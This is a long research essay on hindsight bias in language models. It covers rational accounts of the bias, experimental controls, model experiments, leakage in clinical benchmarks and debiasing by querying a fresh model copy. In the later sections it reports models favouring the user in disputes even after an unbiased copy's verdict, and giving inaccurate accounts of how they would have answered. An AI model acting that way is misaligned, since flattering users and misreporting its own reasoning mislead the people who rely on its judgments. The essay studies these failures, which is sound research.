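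Dorst argues that people who are unsure of their earlier credence in a claim, and think it was a decent guide to the truth, should raise their estimate of that credence when they learn the claim is true. Dorst compares this to estimating someone else's credence. A stranger might guess that Dorst's brother is 60% confident that Dorst likes broccoli. On learning that Dorst does like it, the stranger should raise that estimate, because the brother probably knew.

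Let $X$ be the earlier credence in an event $e$, and let $\mathbf{1}_e$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By the definition of conditional expectation,

$$E(X \mid e) - E(X) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X, \mathbf{1}_e)}{P(e)}$$

The covariance is positive when the person expects their earlier credence to have been higher if the event happened than if it did not. Learning that the event happened should therefore raise their estimate of that credence if and only if they trust it in this sense.

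Suppose the earlier credence was either 0.3 or 0.7, and the person considers these equally likely. Suppose also that their credences are calibrated, so that events they gave 0.3 happen 30% of the time and events they gave 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Before they learn the outcome, their best estimate of their credence is 0.50. When they learn that the event happened, the probability that their credence was 0.7 becomes

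$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.7$$

and their best estimate rises to $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.58$. Had the event not happened, it would have fallen to 0.42.

For a calibrated person the rise equals $\operatorname{Var}(X)/E(X)$, here 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, so the formula also limits how much shift can be justified this way. If someone's uncertainty about a credence near 0.5 has a standard deviation of 5 points, it justifies a rise of only half a point. Fischhoff's students rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average when they had to ignore it, and with four possible outcomes the average starting point was 25%. To justify that rise in full, they would have needed a standard deviation of about 15 points, which isn't absurd for people who had just learned about the war from a 150-word description.

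In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), which inspired Dorst's argument, Hedden asks how strongly the earlier evidence supported what happened. The outcome can help answer this in two ways. First, it is a clue to what evidence people had at the time, since a briefing for a jury never includes everything a railway employee saw. Second, it is a clue to what the known evidence supported. Hedden imagines someone who studied statistics years ago, is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer, and can't quite remember a formula. One version of the formula puts an exposed person's chance of cancer at 0.999 and the other at 0.001. If that person then develops the cancer, the first version was probably right. The second kind of clue is more relevant to a language model, which may have all the earlier text in front of it and still not know what it would have concluded from it. Hedden accepts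 that people can shift their judgments further than the evidence warrants, or shift them to protect their self-esteem.

*A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias* reaches a similar conclusion about memory. It models recall as a statistical problem in which a person uses the disclosed number as evidence about their original estimate. The model fits experiments in which hindsight bias appeared only when people found the number plausible.

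### Objections, and when the argument lapses

Critics of Dorst's essay said he had answered the wrong question. They argued that forecasters who are asked what they predicted last year should repeat the number they gave, because adjusting it to fit the outcome would make their record look better than it was. One critic denied that there is any true credence behind an honest number. On this view, an exam candidate who later sees the answers is not entitled to say they knew them at the time. Dorst replied that treating people as certain of their own credences is a radical idealisation, and that the first number may be a poor estimate of what they thought.

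The critics are right that when a number is on record, "What figure did you give?" has an exact answer, and the outcome is no evidence against the record. Their claim that nothing underlies the number is less convincing for a language model, because repeated sampling measures how often the model would give each answer, and this can differ considerably from the confidence the model states.

Whether Dorst's argument justifies a measured shift depends on whether the foresight estimate is a stated number or a sampled credence. In the worked example, the person first says 50% and later says 58%, so a test based on stated numbers finds a shift of 8 points. Now suppose a researcher samples a model and finds that its credence was 0.3 for half the events and 0.7 for the rest. Among the events that happened, 70% come from the 0.7 half, so the measured credences also average 0.58. If the model cannot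 tell the halves apart and rationally reports 58% each time, its mean shift is zero, though its mean error per item is about 17 points. The argument therefore does not justify a positive mean shift when the baseline is sampled, the answers are true and the model is calibrated.

If answers are disclosed at random, the measured credences average 0.50 whichever answer the model sees, but a model that believes the answer will still report 58%. Its report is 8 points too high on average, although a reasonable reporter would make the same mistake.

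The argument lapses altogether in several situations:

- The earlier number is still visible in the conversation. The model then has no uncertainty about what it said, the variance is zero, and any shift in its report of that number is an error.
- The earlier probability was obvious, as with a fair coin. Dorst points to evidence that clear objective probabilities reduce or remove hindsight bias in people.
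- The earlier confidence carried no information about the truth. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before it attempted mathematics problems ranked them no better than chance, so learning that it had solved one would be no reason to think it had been confident.
- The model knows that the experimenter chose the disclosed answer at random, which makes the answer useless as evidence.

A shift may also come from the wording of the question. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2023) adds pragmatic influences to the usual accounts of the bias. These concern how people interpret the experimenter's question. "How likely was this?" can mean how likely it seemed then or how likely it looks now. A model that takes it to mean the second has misread the question, which is a different error from misjudging its earlier state.

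### Controls for a test on a language model

Several controls help to separate the effect of the answer from other reasons why a report might differ from the estimate.

**False as well as true answers.** If every disclosed answer is true, a model that happens to reason better the second time will move towards it without being influenced by it. A false answer pulls the other way. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, disclosed each of two possible outcomes in turn and averaged the shifts:

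$$\bar{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_1 - f_1) + (y_2 - f_2)\right]$$

Here $f_k$ is the foresight probability of outcome $k$, and $y_k$ is the model's report of that probability after learning that outcome $k$ occurred. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, a general drift towards one of them cancels out. False answers must be plausible, because a model may recognise a silly one and ignore it. Jhang also asked for the current probability $p_k$ of each outcome after disclosing it. A model that has accepted the outcome should report nearly 100%, so the average shortfall, $\tfrac{1}{2}[(100 - p_1) + (100 - p_2)]$, measures how far the model is from accepting the outcomes. A zero shift is weak evidence that a model can report its earlier estimate if it never believed the answer.

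The group that isn't shown the answer should otherwise get the same retrospective question as the other groups. Jhang asked for a plain prediction in the foresight question, but in the hindsight question asked the model to set the outcome aside and reconstruct a prediction. As Jhang acknowledges, a difference between the two can therefore reflect the wording as well as the answer.

**Repeated sampling.** Each question needs several independent calls with the answer and several without it. The spread among the calls without it gives the noise level, and quadrupling the number of samples halves the standard error. Noise can also create a false shift if the researcher selects questions by their first score. For example, some questions with first estimates below 50% scored low by chance, and their next estimates will tend to be higher whether or not the model has seen the answer. Choosing the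 questions with one batch of samples and scoring them with another avoids this.

The test needs items whose outcomes the model has not memorised. If the model learned an outcome in training, its estimate may already be near 100% before it sees the answer, with no room to rise. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a check for memorisation. The model is given a company and a date but no financial information, and the researcher reads the probability it assigns to "up", "down" and "unknown", the only answers allowed. For Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.97, and spending did rise. A high probability for "up" or "down" suggests that the model remembers the outcome, though it could also be a confident guess about a company that was expanding fast.

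A model may repeat a number simply because it is in the prompt, so the researcher needs to check for copying. In a separate task, Jhang counted an answer as an echo if it fell within 0.75 percentage points of a percentage in the question. Some matches will happen by chance, so the researcher also needs to measure how often the model gives the same number when the prompt doesn't contain it. The check has to cover the model's own first estimate as well as the disclosed answer, because a model that copies its first estimate from the conversation can get a perfect score even if it couldn't have recovered the estimate without it.

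## Tests that put the answer in the conversation

The simplest way to repeat Fischhoff's experiment on a language model is to write one prompt that contains the outcome and one that doesn't, send them in separate calls, and compare the replies. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used paired prompts like these to test 20 models from eight developers for 30 biases known from psychology, including hindsight bias.

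Each bias had a control prompt and a treatment prompt, which were as alike as possible except for the part meant to cause the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, a marketing manager must decide what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service, and the treatment prompt begins with a question about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. GPT-4o filled in the details from 200 invented management decisions, with five variants of each, for a total of 1,000 tests per bias. The model under test answered the two prompts in independent calls.

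They scored each pair of answers with a single formula:

$$m = k\,\frac{|a_1 - y_1| - |a_2 - y_2|}{\max\left(|a_1 - y_1|,\ |a_2 - y_2|\right)}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the control and treatment answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are reference values chosen for the bias, and $k$ is a constant. The formula puts all 30 biases on one scale, but it can make small movements look large. If both reference values are 0 and $k$ is 1, a move from 50% to 60% scores 0.17 (ignoring the sign), while a move from 0% to 10% scores 1, the maximum. The score therefore can't be converted into a hindsight shift in percentage points.

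Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. This was a good reason to study hindsight bias more closely, but it is weak evidence about current models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened.

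### Four versions of one question

In October and November 2026, Jhang ran an experiment on recent models and measured the shift in percentage points. The experiment used 105 short everyday situations from a public test of common sense, each with two possible outcomes. In an invented example, a woman leaves her umbrella at home on a rainy day, and the outcomes are that she gets wet and that she borrows an umbrella from a colleague. Both could happen, or neither. The pilot used 15 of the situations and the main experiment used the other 90.

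Because the situations are fictional, the model cannot have learned from the news how they ended. It might have learned how real events ended, and asking it would not be a reliable way to find out. Nie (2026) found in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* that GPT-5 answered 76% of a set of dated facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%.

Jhang asked about each outcome in four ways:

- **Foresight.** The model reads the situation and gives the probability of the outcome.
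- **Hindsight with an instruction.** The model also learns that the outcome happened. The prompt tells it to set this aside and reconstruct a prediction "from the situation alone".
- **Hindsight without the instruction.** The model learns the outcome and gets the same retrospective question, but nothing tells it to set the outcome aside.
- **Foresight question repeated.** The model learns the outcome and then gets the original question.

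Jhang sent every question in a separate call, with no tools or web search, and asked each one in two formats. In one format, the model gave a single number. In the other, it gave five estimates with a weight for each, and the weighted average counted as its answer. Two outcomes, four conditions and two formats make 16 calls per situation and 1,440 for each configuration of a model.

The six configurations were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and at high reasoning effort, and two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

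### Reports that fell below the foresight estimate

The table gives the mean hindsight shift in percentage points when the models answered with a single number. The middle column is the sum of the two columns beside it.

| Configuration | Told to set the outcome aside (95% interval) | Not told to | Effect of dropping the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 (−3.6 to −1.0) | +46.0 | +48.3 |
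| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 (−4.8 to −1.6) | +0.8 | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 (−4.0 to 0.0) | +9.0 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 (−6.0 to −2.1) | −3.1 | +0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | +49.6 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 (−12.2 to −3.2) | +46.4 | +54.1 |

When instructed to set the outcome aside, the four commercial configurations reported probabilities 2 to 4 points below their foresight estimates. For example, a model that gave an outcome a 60% probability beforehand would, on average, report afterwards that it would have given about 57%. Fischhoff's students, given a similar instruction, were 9.2 points too high. Qwen3-8B's estimates fell more than those of any commercial configuration, while gpt-oss-120b's showed no average shift.

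The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the intervals suggest. Jhang's analysis plan, published in advance, tested only whether the shift was above zero, as it is in people. None of the four configurations tested this way passed. A check in the opposite direction found their shifts to be below zero, but Jhang reports it as a descriptive diagnostic, not a confirmed result. All four shifts are also smaller than 5 points, the plan's smallest effect of interest. The 25 to 30 people who rated each outcome had not been told what happened, so nobody knows whether these items would produce hindsight bias in people.

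Dropping the instruction had a far larger effect on some models, with rises of about 50 points. The plan included a test of this effect for only two configurations, and both passed, with rises of 3.93 points for Sonnet and 0.85 for Flash at high effort. The larger rises are therefore descriptive too. Jhang left those tests out of the plan mostly because of simulations based on the pilot. But chance can't explain the larger rises, since the 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from 44 to 52 points.

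The middle column may matter more to chatbot users than the reversal. A user who pastes in a solution and asks "Would you have got this?" doesn't normally tell the model to disregard it. Without that instruction, three of the six configurations reported predictions more than 45 points higher than those they made when they hadn't seen the outcome.

It is less clear that these three were misjudging their earlier state. They may have taken the question to be about how likely the outcome was now that it had happened. People's answers also depend on the instructions. Salmen and colleagues had the same participants judge the same outcomes three times, and participants gave lower probabilities when foresight instructions followed hindsight instructions, even though they still knew the outcome. Comparing the third and fourth conditions would help show how the models interpreted the question. If a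 model gives the same number when asked what it would have predicted and when asked how likely the outcome is now, it is probably treating the two as one question.

More reasoning seems to have affected Gemini 3.8 Flash much as the instruction did. Without the instruction, its shift was +9.0 at low effort and −3.1 at high effort, so it apparently discounted the outcome at high effort. The two effort levels aren't strictly comparable, because Jhang collected part of the high-effort data in a later batch.

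### Overcorrection and its rivals

The obvious explanation for the reversal is overcorrection. A model correcting for hindsight bias may discount the outcome too much, as a referee may be too hard on their own child's team. Hindsight bias is a textbook topic, so the models' training data probably covers it. Instructing a model to ignore a person's race or gender could cause the same overcorrection.

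If the instruction causes the overcorrection, removing the instruction should remove the reversal. This happened for Sonnet, whose shift went from −3.2 to +0.8. The reversal remained for Flash at high effort, where the instruction accounts for less than 1 of the 4 points. Either the retrospective question was enough to make Flash correct itself, or something other than overcorrection lowered its answers.

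A downward shift is also harder to defend as rational than the upward shift in Dorst's argument. It would be rational only if the model expected its earlier credences to be lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

Every condition that used the reconstruction wording also disclosed an outcome, so their effects can't be separated. If the phrase "from the situation alone" makes a model slightly more cautious, and so lowers all its answers by 3 points, that would be enough to cause the reversal in Sonnet. Averaging over the two outcomes would not remove this effect, because the answers for both would fall.

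The reversal is about as large as the effect of an incidental change in the request, such as asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number. That change moved the shift for Flash at high effort from −4.0 to +0.5 and the shift for Sonnet from −3.2 to −1.4. Both changes passed Jhang's preregistered tests, although neither was clearly larger than 5 points. The shift for GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed, while the shift for gpt-oss-120b rose from zero to about +6, the same direction as in humans. In a later set of probability problems, Jhang found that asking four models to attach weights to their estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points, while the arithmetic of weighting changed them by less than 0.1.

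This is the most serious alternative explanation to overcorrection, and it would be easy to test. The researcher would ask the reconstruction question, word for word, of a fresh copy of the model that has not been shown the outcome. If its answers are already 3 points lower than the plain predictions, the outcome did not cause the reversal.

The common-sense test dates from 2011, so a model may have memorised its items during training, along with labels marking the more plausible outcome. This could push the foresight estimate for that outcome close to 100% and hide an upward shift, but it would also push the estimate for the other outcome towards zero, leaving it plenty of room to rise. If the retrospective wording then weakened the model's memory of the labels, the high estimates would fall and the low ones would rise, so the average would change little. Memorisation may well have affected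 individual items, but it does not easily explain a drop averaged over both outcomes.

**Noisy baselines.** Jhang asked most questions only once in each condition and repeated just 12 of the 90 situations. With a single call, the foresight estimate for any one item may be far from the model's usual answer. Jhang lists this as a possible influence on the reversal, but most of the error should cancel in the mean, because random error is as likely to make a baseline too low as too high, and the mean covers 180 outcomes that nobody had selected by their scores. With so few repeated calls, though, it is hard to distinguish real misreports on individual items by gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift was zero, from ordinary variation.

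**Surprise.** In people, the bias can reverse when an outcome is hard to explain. If this also happens in models, the drop should come mainly from the less likely outcome of each pair. Testing this takes two batches of foresight calls, one to identify the less likely outcome and another to measure the shift.

A separate experiment by Jhang may help explain why the outcome did not pull these models' estimates upwards. One account of the human bias is that people start from the answer and adjust too little. Jhang gave the models 50 questions with numerical answers, together with a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low. When the prompt said the number came from a random generator, it had almost no average effect on the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the prompt said the same number came from a reliable source, raising it moved their estimates by a little under half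 as much, on a logarithmic scale. So how far these two models move towards a number depends on what the prompt says about it, which fits the large effect that an instruction to set the outcome aside had on GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the models already knew many of the answers, which makes a random number easy to ignore.

The repeated foresight question checked whether the models believed the outcomes, and the response format affected these answers too. When gpt-oss-120b gave five estimates instead of one, it was 10.7 points further from certainty about an outcome it had just learned. This was the only effect among the 45 tests in Jhang's plan that clearly exceeded its threshold. Sonnet moved 4.2 points closer to certainty. In gpt-oss-120b, the five-estimate format weakened belief in the outcome and also raised the reconstructed prediction, so weak belief can't explain why its shift was zero when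 it gave a single number.

### Hindsight in medical records

Medical records are more realistic test material because they show what doctors knew at each point and what happened later. Jhang cites *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), in which models compared clinical timelines and their judgments shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias. The shift was in the same direction as in humans, whereas it was reversed on the everyday situations.

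Such a shift may be partly justified, because a later test result is evidence about what was wrong with the patient all along. Whether the shift is an error depends on whether the question was about the patient's condition at the time or about what a doctor could have concluded then.

Medical tests also have trouble keeping the answer out of the foresight condition. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, examined the cases that researchers use to test language models as diagnosticians. Researchers commonly rewrite these cases from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues took 1,053 emergency admissions and prepared several versions of each. Four models read one version at a time and ranked 50 groups of diagnoses. Their top choice was correct this often:

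| What the models read | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Information from triage and from before the admission | 25.4% |
| A summary in the style of existing benchmarks | 39.7% |
| The patient history from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting diagnostic terms from every version, the usual precaution, lowered all the scores by 3 to 5 points but left the gaps between them unchanged. Words such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut) still pointed to the answer. The gaps weren't due to writing style, since rewriting the triage version as a narrative added only 1.5 points. In a replication on 1,091 other patients, with a decision rule fixed in advance, the benchmark summary added 11.1 points and the discharge history added 18.1.

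Zhu and colleagues treat these gaps as an upper bound on hindsight because some of the extra information was available at the time. The triage version leaves out the account of the illness that a doctor would have taken on arrival. Even so, a researcher who takes the foresight prompt from a discharge summary and then reveals the diagnosis may find little shift, because the prompt already gave away much of the answer.

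The same study also tested how knowing the outcome affects the evidence a model reconstructs. Some benchmarks let the model under test order examinations that the real patient never had, and a second model, the simulator, invents the results. Benchmark builders worry that a simulator that knows the diagnosis will invent results that point to it. Telling simulators the diagnosis made almost no difference. A classifier that guessed the diagnosis from the results became at most 1.4 points more accurate. But all the simulators in this comparison had read the discharge history, so even those not told the diagnosis could often have inferred it.

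Removing that history as well had a clearer effect. Zhu and colleagues looked at laboratory results that were normal in the real patient but are abnormal in most patients with the same disease. A 32-billion-parameter simulator made 61% of them abnormal when it had the history and the diagnosis, but only 39% when it had just the patient's sex and main complaint. It filled in the past with what usually accompanies the known outcome. Fischhoff's students similarly saw the officers' late caution as more relevant after learning of a British victory. Typical results are the best guess for someone who knows only the diagnosis, so the simulator's guesses are not simply mistakes. They become a problem when a reader takes the invented results as a record of what the doctors would have seen.

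### The missing memory design

In Jhang's experiment, the models gave hindsight reports without having made a prediction earlier in the same conversation. This makes it a hypothetical design, even if the researcher collected foresight estimates separately. A search of recent preprints found no true memory design run on a language model.

The gap matters because the two designs can give different results. Salmen and colleagues found the bias in people with both designs in a single experiment, but in Fischhoff's quiz experiments the memory group showed a smaller effect than the hypothetical group. Jhang's data don't show whether a model that had first estimated 60% would later report 57%, 60% or something close to 100%.

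A model can usually copy its first number from the conversation, but if the researcher deletes the whole exchange, the design becomes hypothetical again. A compromise would be to delete the number but keep the reasoning that the model wrote before giving it. Suppose a model explains why a woman without an umbrella will probably get wet, puts the probability at 70%, and later learns that she did get wet. The edited conversation would contain the explanation and the outcome but not the 70%. The model would then have a partial trace of its earlier judgment, much as a person does. A control conversation with the same explanation but no outcome would show how accurately the model can recover the number from the explanation alone.

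## Asking a copy of the model that has not seen the information

A manager who knows a job applicant's race can only guess what they would have decided without knowing it. A language model can make the same guess, and a researcher can check it by sending the case, with the race removed, to a fresh copy of the model. In January 2026, Christian and Mazor ran this check on GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) and Qwen2.5-7B (released in September 2024), then let each model consult its copy before deciding. Both models are old by late 2026, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models.

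The experiment follows the hypothetical design, but the information is a detail about a person, whereas Jhang disclosed the outcome of an event. In both cases, an accurate report requires setting aside something already known.

### The 520 decisions

The cases came from DiscrimEval, a public set of dilemmas with a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether to award them a scholarship or move them up the list for a kidney transplant. A language model wrote the variants for different races, genders and ages, but they also differed in other ways. A 60-year-old white woman applying to join the military was described as "elderly", while a Black woman of the same age was described as "young". Of the sets of prompts that should have differed only by race, 91% also differed in other words.

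Christian and Mazor therefore turned each scenario into a template with gaps for race, gender and pronouns. They dropped five of the 70 scenarios, including two in which "no" was the better result for the person. They filled the other 65 templates with each combination of four racial groups and two genders, which gave 520 prompts. They also made 65 stripped versions, which left out race and gender and used "they" throughout.

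They scored answers in logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The response to a case is

$$r = \ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}} = \ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of each answer. A response of 0 means that the model is evenly split, 2 means that it favours "yes" with a probability of 88%, and −2 means that it favours "no" just as strongly. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

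The stripped versions show what each model decides when it doesn't know the person's race or gender. The error is the average distance from that answer, in either direction:

$$E = \frac{1}{520}\sum_{i=1}^{520} \left| r_i - r_i^{\text{stripped}} \right|$$

This is the per-item error from the hindsight tests, measured in logits, with the fresh copy's answer as the baseline.

### What the models thought they would have decided

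Each model answered the 520 prompts with no special instruction, and again when asked what its decision would have been if it hadn't known the person's gender or race. The question made both models less accurate about their own uninformed decisions:

| Model | Error with no special instruction | Error when asked what it would have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.34 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.85 | 9.24 |

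If Qwen gave "yes" and "no" equal probability on a stripped case, an error of 1.34 logits would move its probability of "yes" to 79% or 21%. An error of 5.46 would move it above 99% or below 1%. Many of these errors need not change a decision, though, because a model that goes from 10 logits in favour of "yes" to 19 answers "yes" both times.

The error grew even when the average bias between groups shrank. Suppose a model responds with 1 to the stripped version of a case, 0 when the person is a man, and 2 when the person is a woman. The gap between the man and the woman is 2, and the error is 1. If the model responds with 7 for both when asked to imagine not knowing, the gap disappears but the error rises to 6. A test that measured only the gap would count the instruction as a success, even though the model isn't responding as it would have if it had not known who the people were.

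As with Jhang's reversal, part of the error may come from the wording. The same control would test this, by putting the hypothetical question to a fresh copy that has only the stripped case. For Qwen, the researchers also supplied the opening words of the reply (a prefill), which changed with the instruction. GPT-4.1 had no prefill and the same system prompt throughout, so changes in the prefill can't explain why its error rose. Whatever the cause, both models' replies to the hypothetical question were worse estimates of their uninformed decisions than their ordinary answers were.

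Christian and Mazor also tried having the case rewritten inside the conversation. The user asked the model to remove the race and gender, and the researchers inserted a correct rewrite as though the model had written it. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to judge only the rewritten case. This didn't reliably recover the uninformed answer either. The original was still in the context window, where the model could draw on it. Poor editing can't explain the result, because the researchers supplied the rewrite.

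### Letting the model call the copy

The remedy gives the model a tool that sends a prompt to a new instance of the same version. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the full case and writes a version without the race and gender.
2. The tool sends that version to a fresh copy.
3. The copy answers "yes" or "no".
4. The original model reads the answer and makes its own decision.

To test the last step separately, Christian and Mazor supplied a correctly stripped prompt and measured how the model responded to each possible answer from the copy. If the copy says "yes" with probability $q$, the model's overall chance of saying "yes" is

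$$P(\text{yes}) = q\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy says yes}) + (1 - q)\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy says no})$$

Suppose the copy says "yes" with probability $q = 0.70$, and the model says "yes" 95% of the time after the copy says "yes" and 5% of the time after it says "no". The model's overall chance of saying "yes" is then 68%, close to the copy's 70%. A model that ignored the copy would be equally likely to say "yes" after either answer.

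Under all three debiasing instructions, both models overwhelmingly followed the copy. Their decisions were closer to the uninformed ones than their ordinary answers were, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. Without a debiasing instruction, they still mostly followed the copy, though less often.

The models were less dependable when they had to decide whether to use the tool. Qwen often called it in the race and gender cases, whereas GPT-4.1 almost never did unless an instruction mentioned bias. The pattern reversed in a second experiment, on disputes, where Qwen's probability of calling the tool was close to zero for almost every prompt and GPT-4.1 called it about 20% to 70% of the time, most often when it had no debiasing instruction. Some of the prompts that the models wrote for the copy still mentioned the person's race or gender, or revealed gender through a pronoun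 such as "she", and the prompts about disputes often left out information that the copy needed. A working system would therefore need to check the stripped prompt before sending it.

### Disputes in which the user takes part

The second experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user regardless of the merits. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about when to wash up. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, and the user asked which side the model would take. They made four versions of each dispute by swapping which account belonged to the user and which came first, for a total of 240 prompts.

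Labelling an account as the user's own raised Qwen's support for it by an average of 16.1 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 logits when it was given instructions. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.9 logits against the user, while the other instructions reduced its bias towards the user to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits.

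For the fresh copy, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Qwen followed the copy's verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 79% of the time. The bias became much smaller but remained significant, because both models were more likely to follow a verdict that favoured the user:

| Model | Followed a verdict for the user | Followed a verdict against the user |
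|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 76% |

The difference was significant in all but two combinations of model and instruction. Qwen's overall rate of 85% is lower than both of its rates in the table, so the overall rate and the table presumably cover different sets of instructions.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they favoured the user even when the conversation contained an unbiased answer. This is partly convincing, since a model given the copy's verdict can't have favoured the user merely because it couldn't work out what it would have said without the labels.

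The word "knowingly" claims more than that. It implies that the model somehow registers its answer as biased and gives it anyway, and a much simpler process would produce the same figures. Suppose the copy's verdict moves the final response by $w$ logits towards that verdict, and the label "my side" moves it by $b$ logits towards the user. The chances of following the copy are then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w+b)}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w-b)}}$$

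for verdicts for and against the user. Setting $w = 2.42$ and $b = 0.33$ gives Qwen's 94% and 89%, and setting $w = 1.37$ and $b = 0.22$ gives GPT-4.1's 83% and 76%. This treats average rates as if they came from a single case, but it shows that a small leftover pull towards the user is enough. Nothing in the calculation stands for awareness of being unfair.

Models also weigh advice unevenly for reasons unrelated to pleasing a user. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model's confidence in its first answer was 0.21 higher when that answer was visible. When the answer was hidden and another model's advice opposed it, the model changed its answer up to 85% of the time. The disputes contained no written first answer, but a model might similarly keep a preference it had formed while reading.

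A better test of whether the model knowingly favors the user would use a dispute between two strangers in which something else, such as the order of the accounts, makes the model prefer one side. If the model overrides the copy just as selectively there, the overriding has little to do with the user. The researcher could also ask the model, after it overrides the copy, which verdict was less biased. If the model picks the copy's verdict and still sides with the user, that would be better evidence of knowing bias than the rates in the table.

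### Hypothetical consistency

The idea of checking a model's guess about itself against a separate call is older than these experiments. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, called a model hypothetically consistent if it can predict what its output would be in another context. Write $g(p)$ for the model's reply to a prompt $p$, and $h(p)$ for a prompt that asks what its reply to $p$ would be. Consistency requires

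$$g(h(p)) \sim g(p)$$

where $\sim$ means that the two replies have the same meaning.

Each model read the start of a passage from Wikipedia or an everyday conversation and wrote the next few words. It then had to pick out its own continuation from five options, which also included the continuations of three other models and the original text. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than that. The largest, davinci-003, scored 26% to 31% on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on conversations. GPT-4 did better when given more words.

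This test is less demanding than Christian and Mazor's, because the model sees the whole prompt and doesn't have to ignore anything. But it also measures whether the model recognises its own style, and a wrong choice may only mean that the two continuations were hard to tell apart.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a simple mathematics problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Asked whether it would change their answer, both models answered no. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code for a small task would use one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. Across 18 models, Zeng and colleagues found some skill at such predictions, but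 well short of the maximum.

Models are also poor at finding the point at which their answer would change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. With no limit on the edit, they succeeded, but they changed far more than they needed to.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, come closest to repeating the hypothetical design on recent models. They tested ten models that accept images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, without extended reasoning. In one task, a model saw a film's plot summary and poster, named its genres, and said what it would have answered from each alone. The researchers then ran it on each alone. The table shows which inputs would have been enough to produce the answer it gave with both:

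| Enough for the same answer | According to the models | In separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plot summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

Adding the first and third rows shows that the models claimed the plot summary would have led them to the same answer in 77% of cases, but it did so in 45% of all cases. They overstated how much they could have inferred from the plot summary alone, much as people overstate what they would have known without the answer. For the poster, the totals are 37% and 36%, so the models' claims were about right on average, though they may still have been wrong about individual films.

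Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which required lists of genres to match exactly, so dropping one minor genre counted as a different answer. Asking for the self-report also changed some answers by itself. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In a related test, models saw one input and predicted whether adding the other would change their answer. For the films, the typical predicted rate of change was 9.6%, while the typical observed rate was 70.1%. With a looser match between lists, the observed rate was still 62.9%.

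### What a fresh copy cannot remove

A fresh copy has the same weights as the model, so it has the same general biases and whatever the model learned in training. If the model is harsh towards tenants, the fresh copy will be too, and the two will agree.

The remaining text may also reveal the deleted information. A case about maternity leave suggests that the person is a woman even when every pronoun is "they". If no clue remains, the copy may still make an assumption, for example that a nurse is a woman, so its answer may not be neutral. The deleted detail is sometimes relevant, and Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness can require knowing certain facts about a person.

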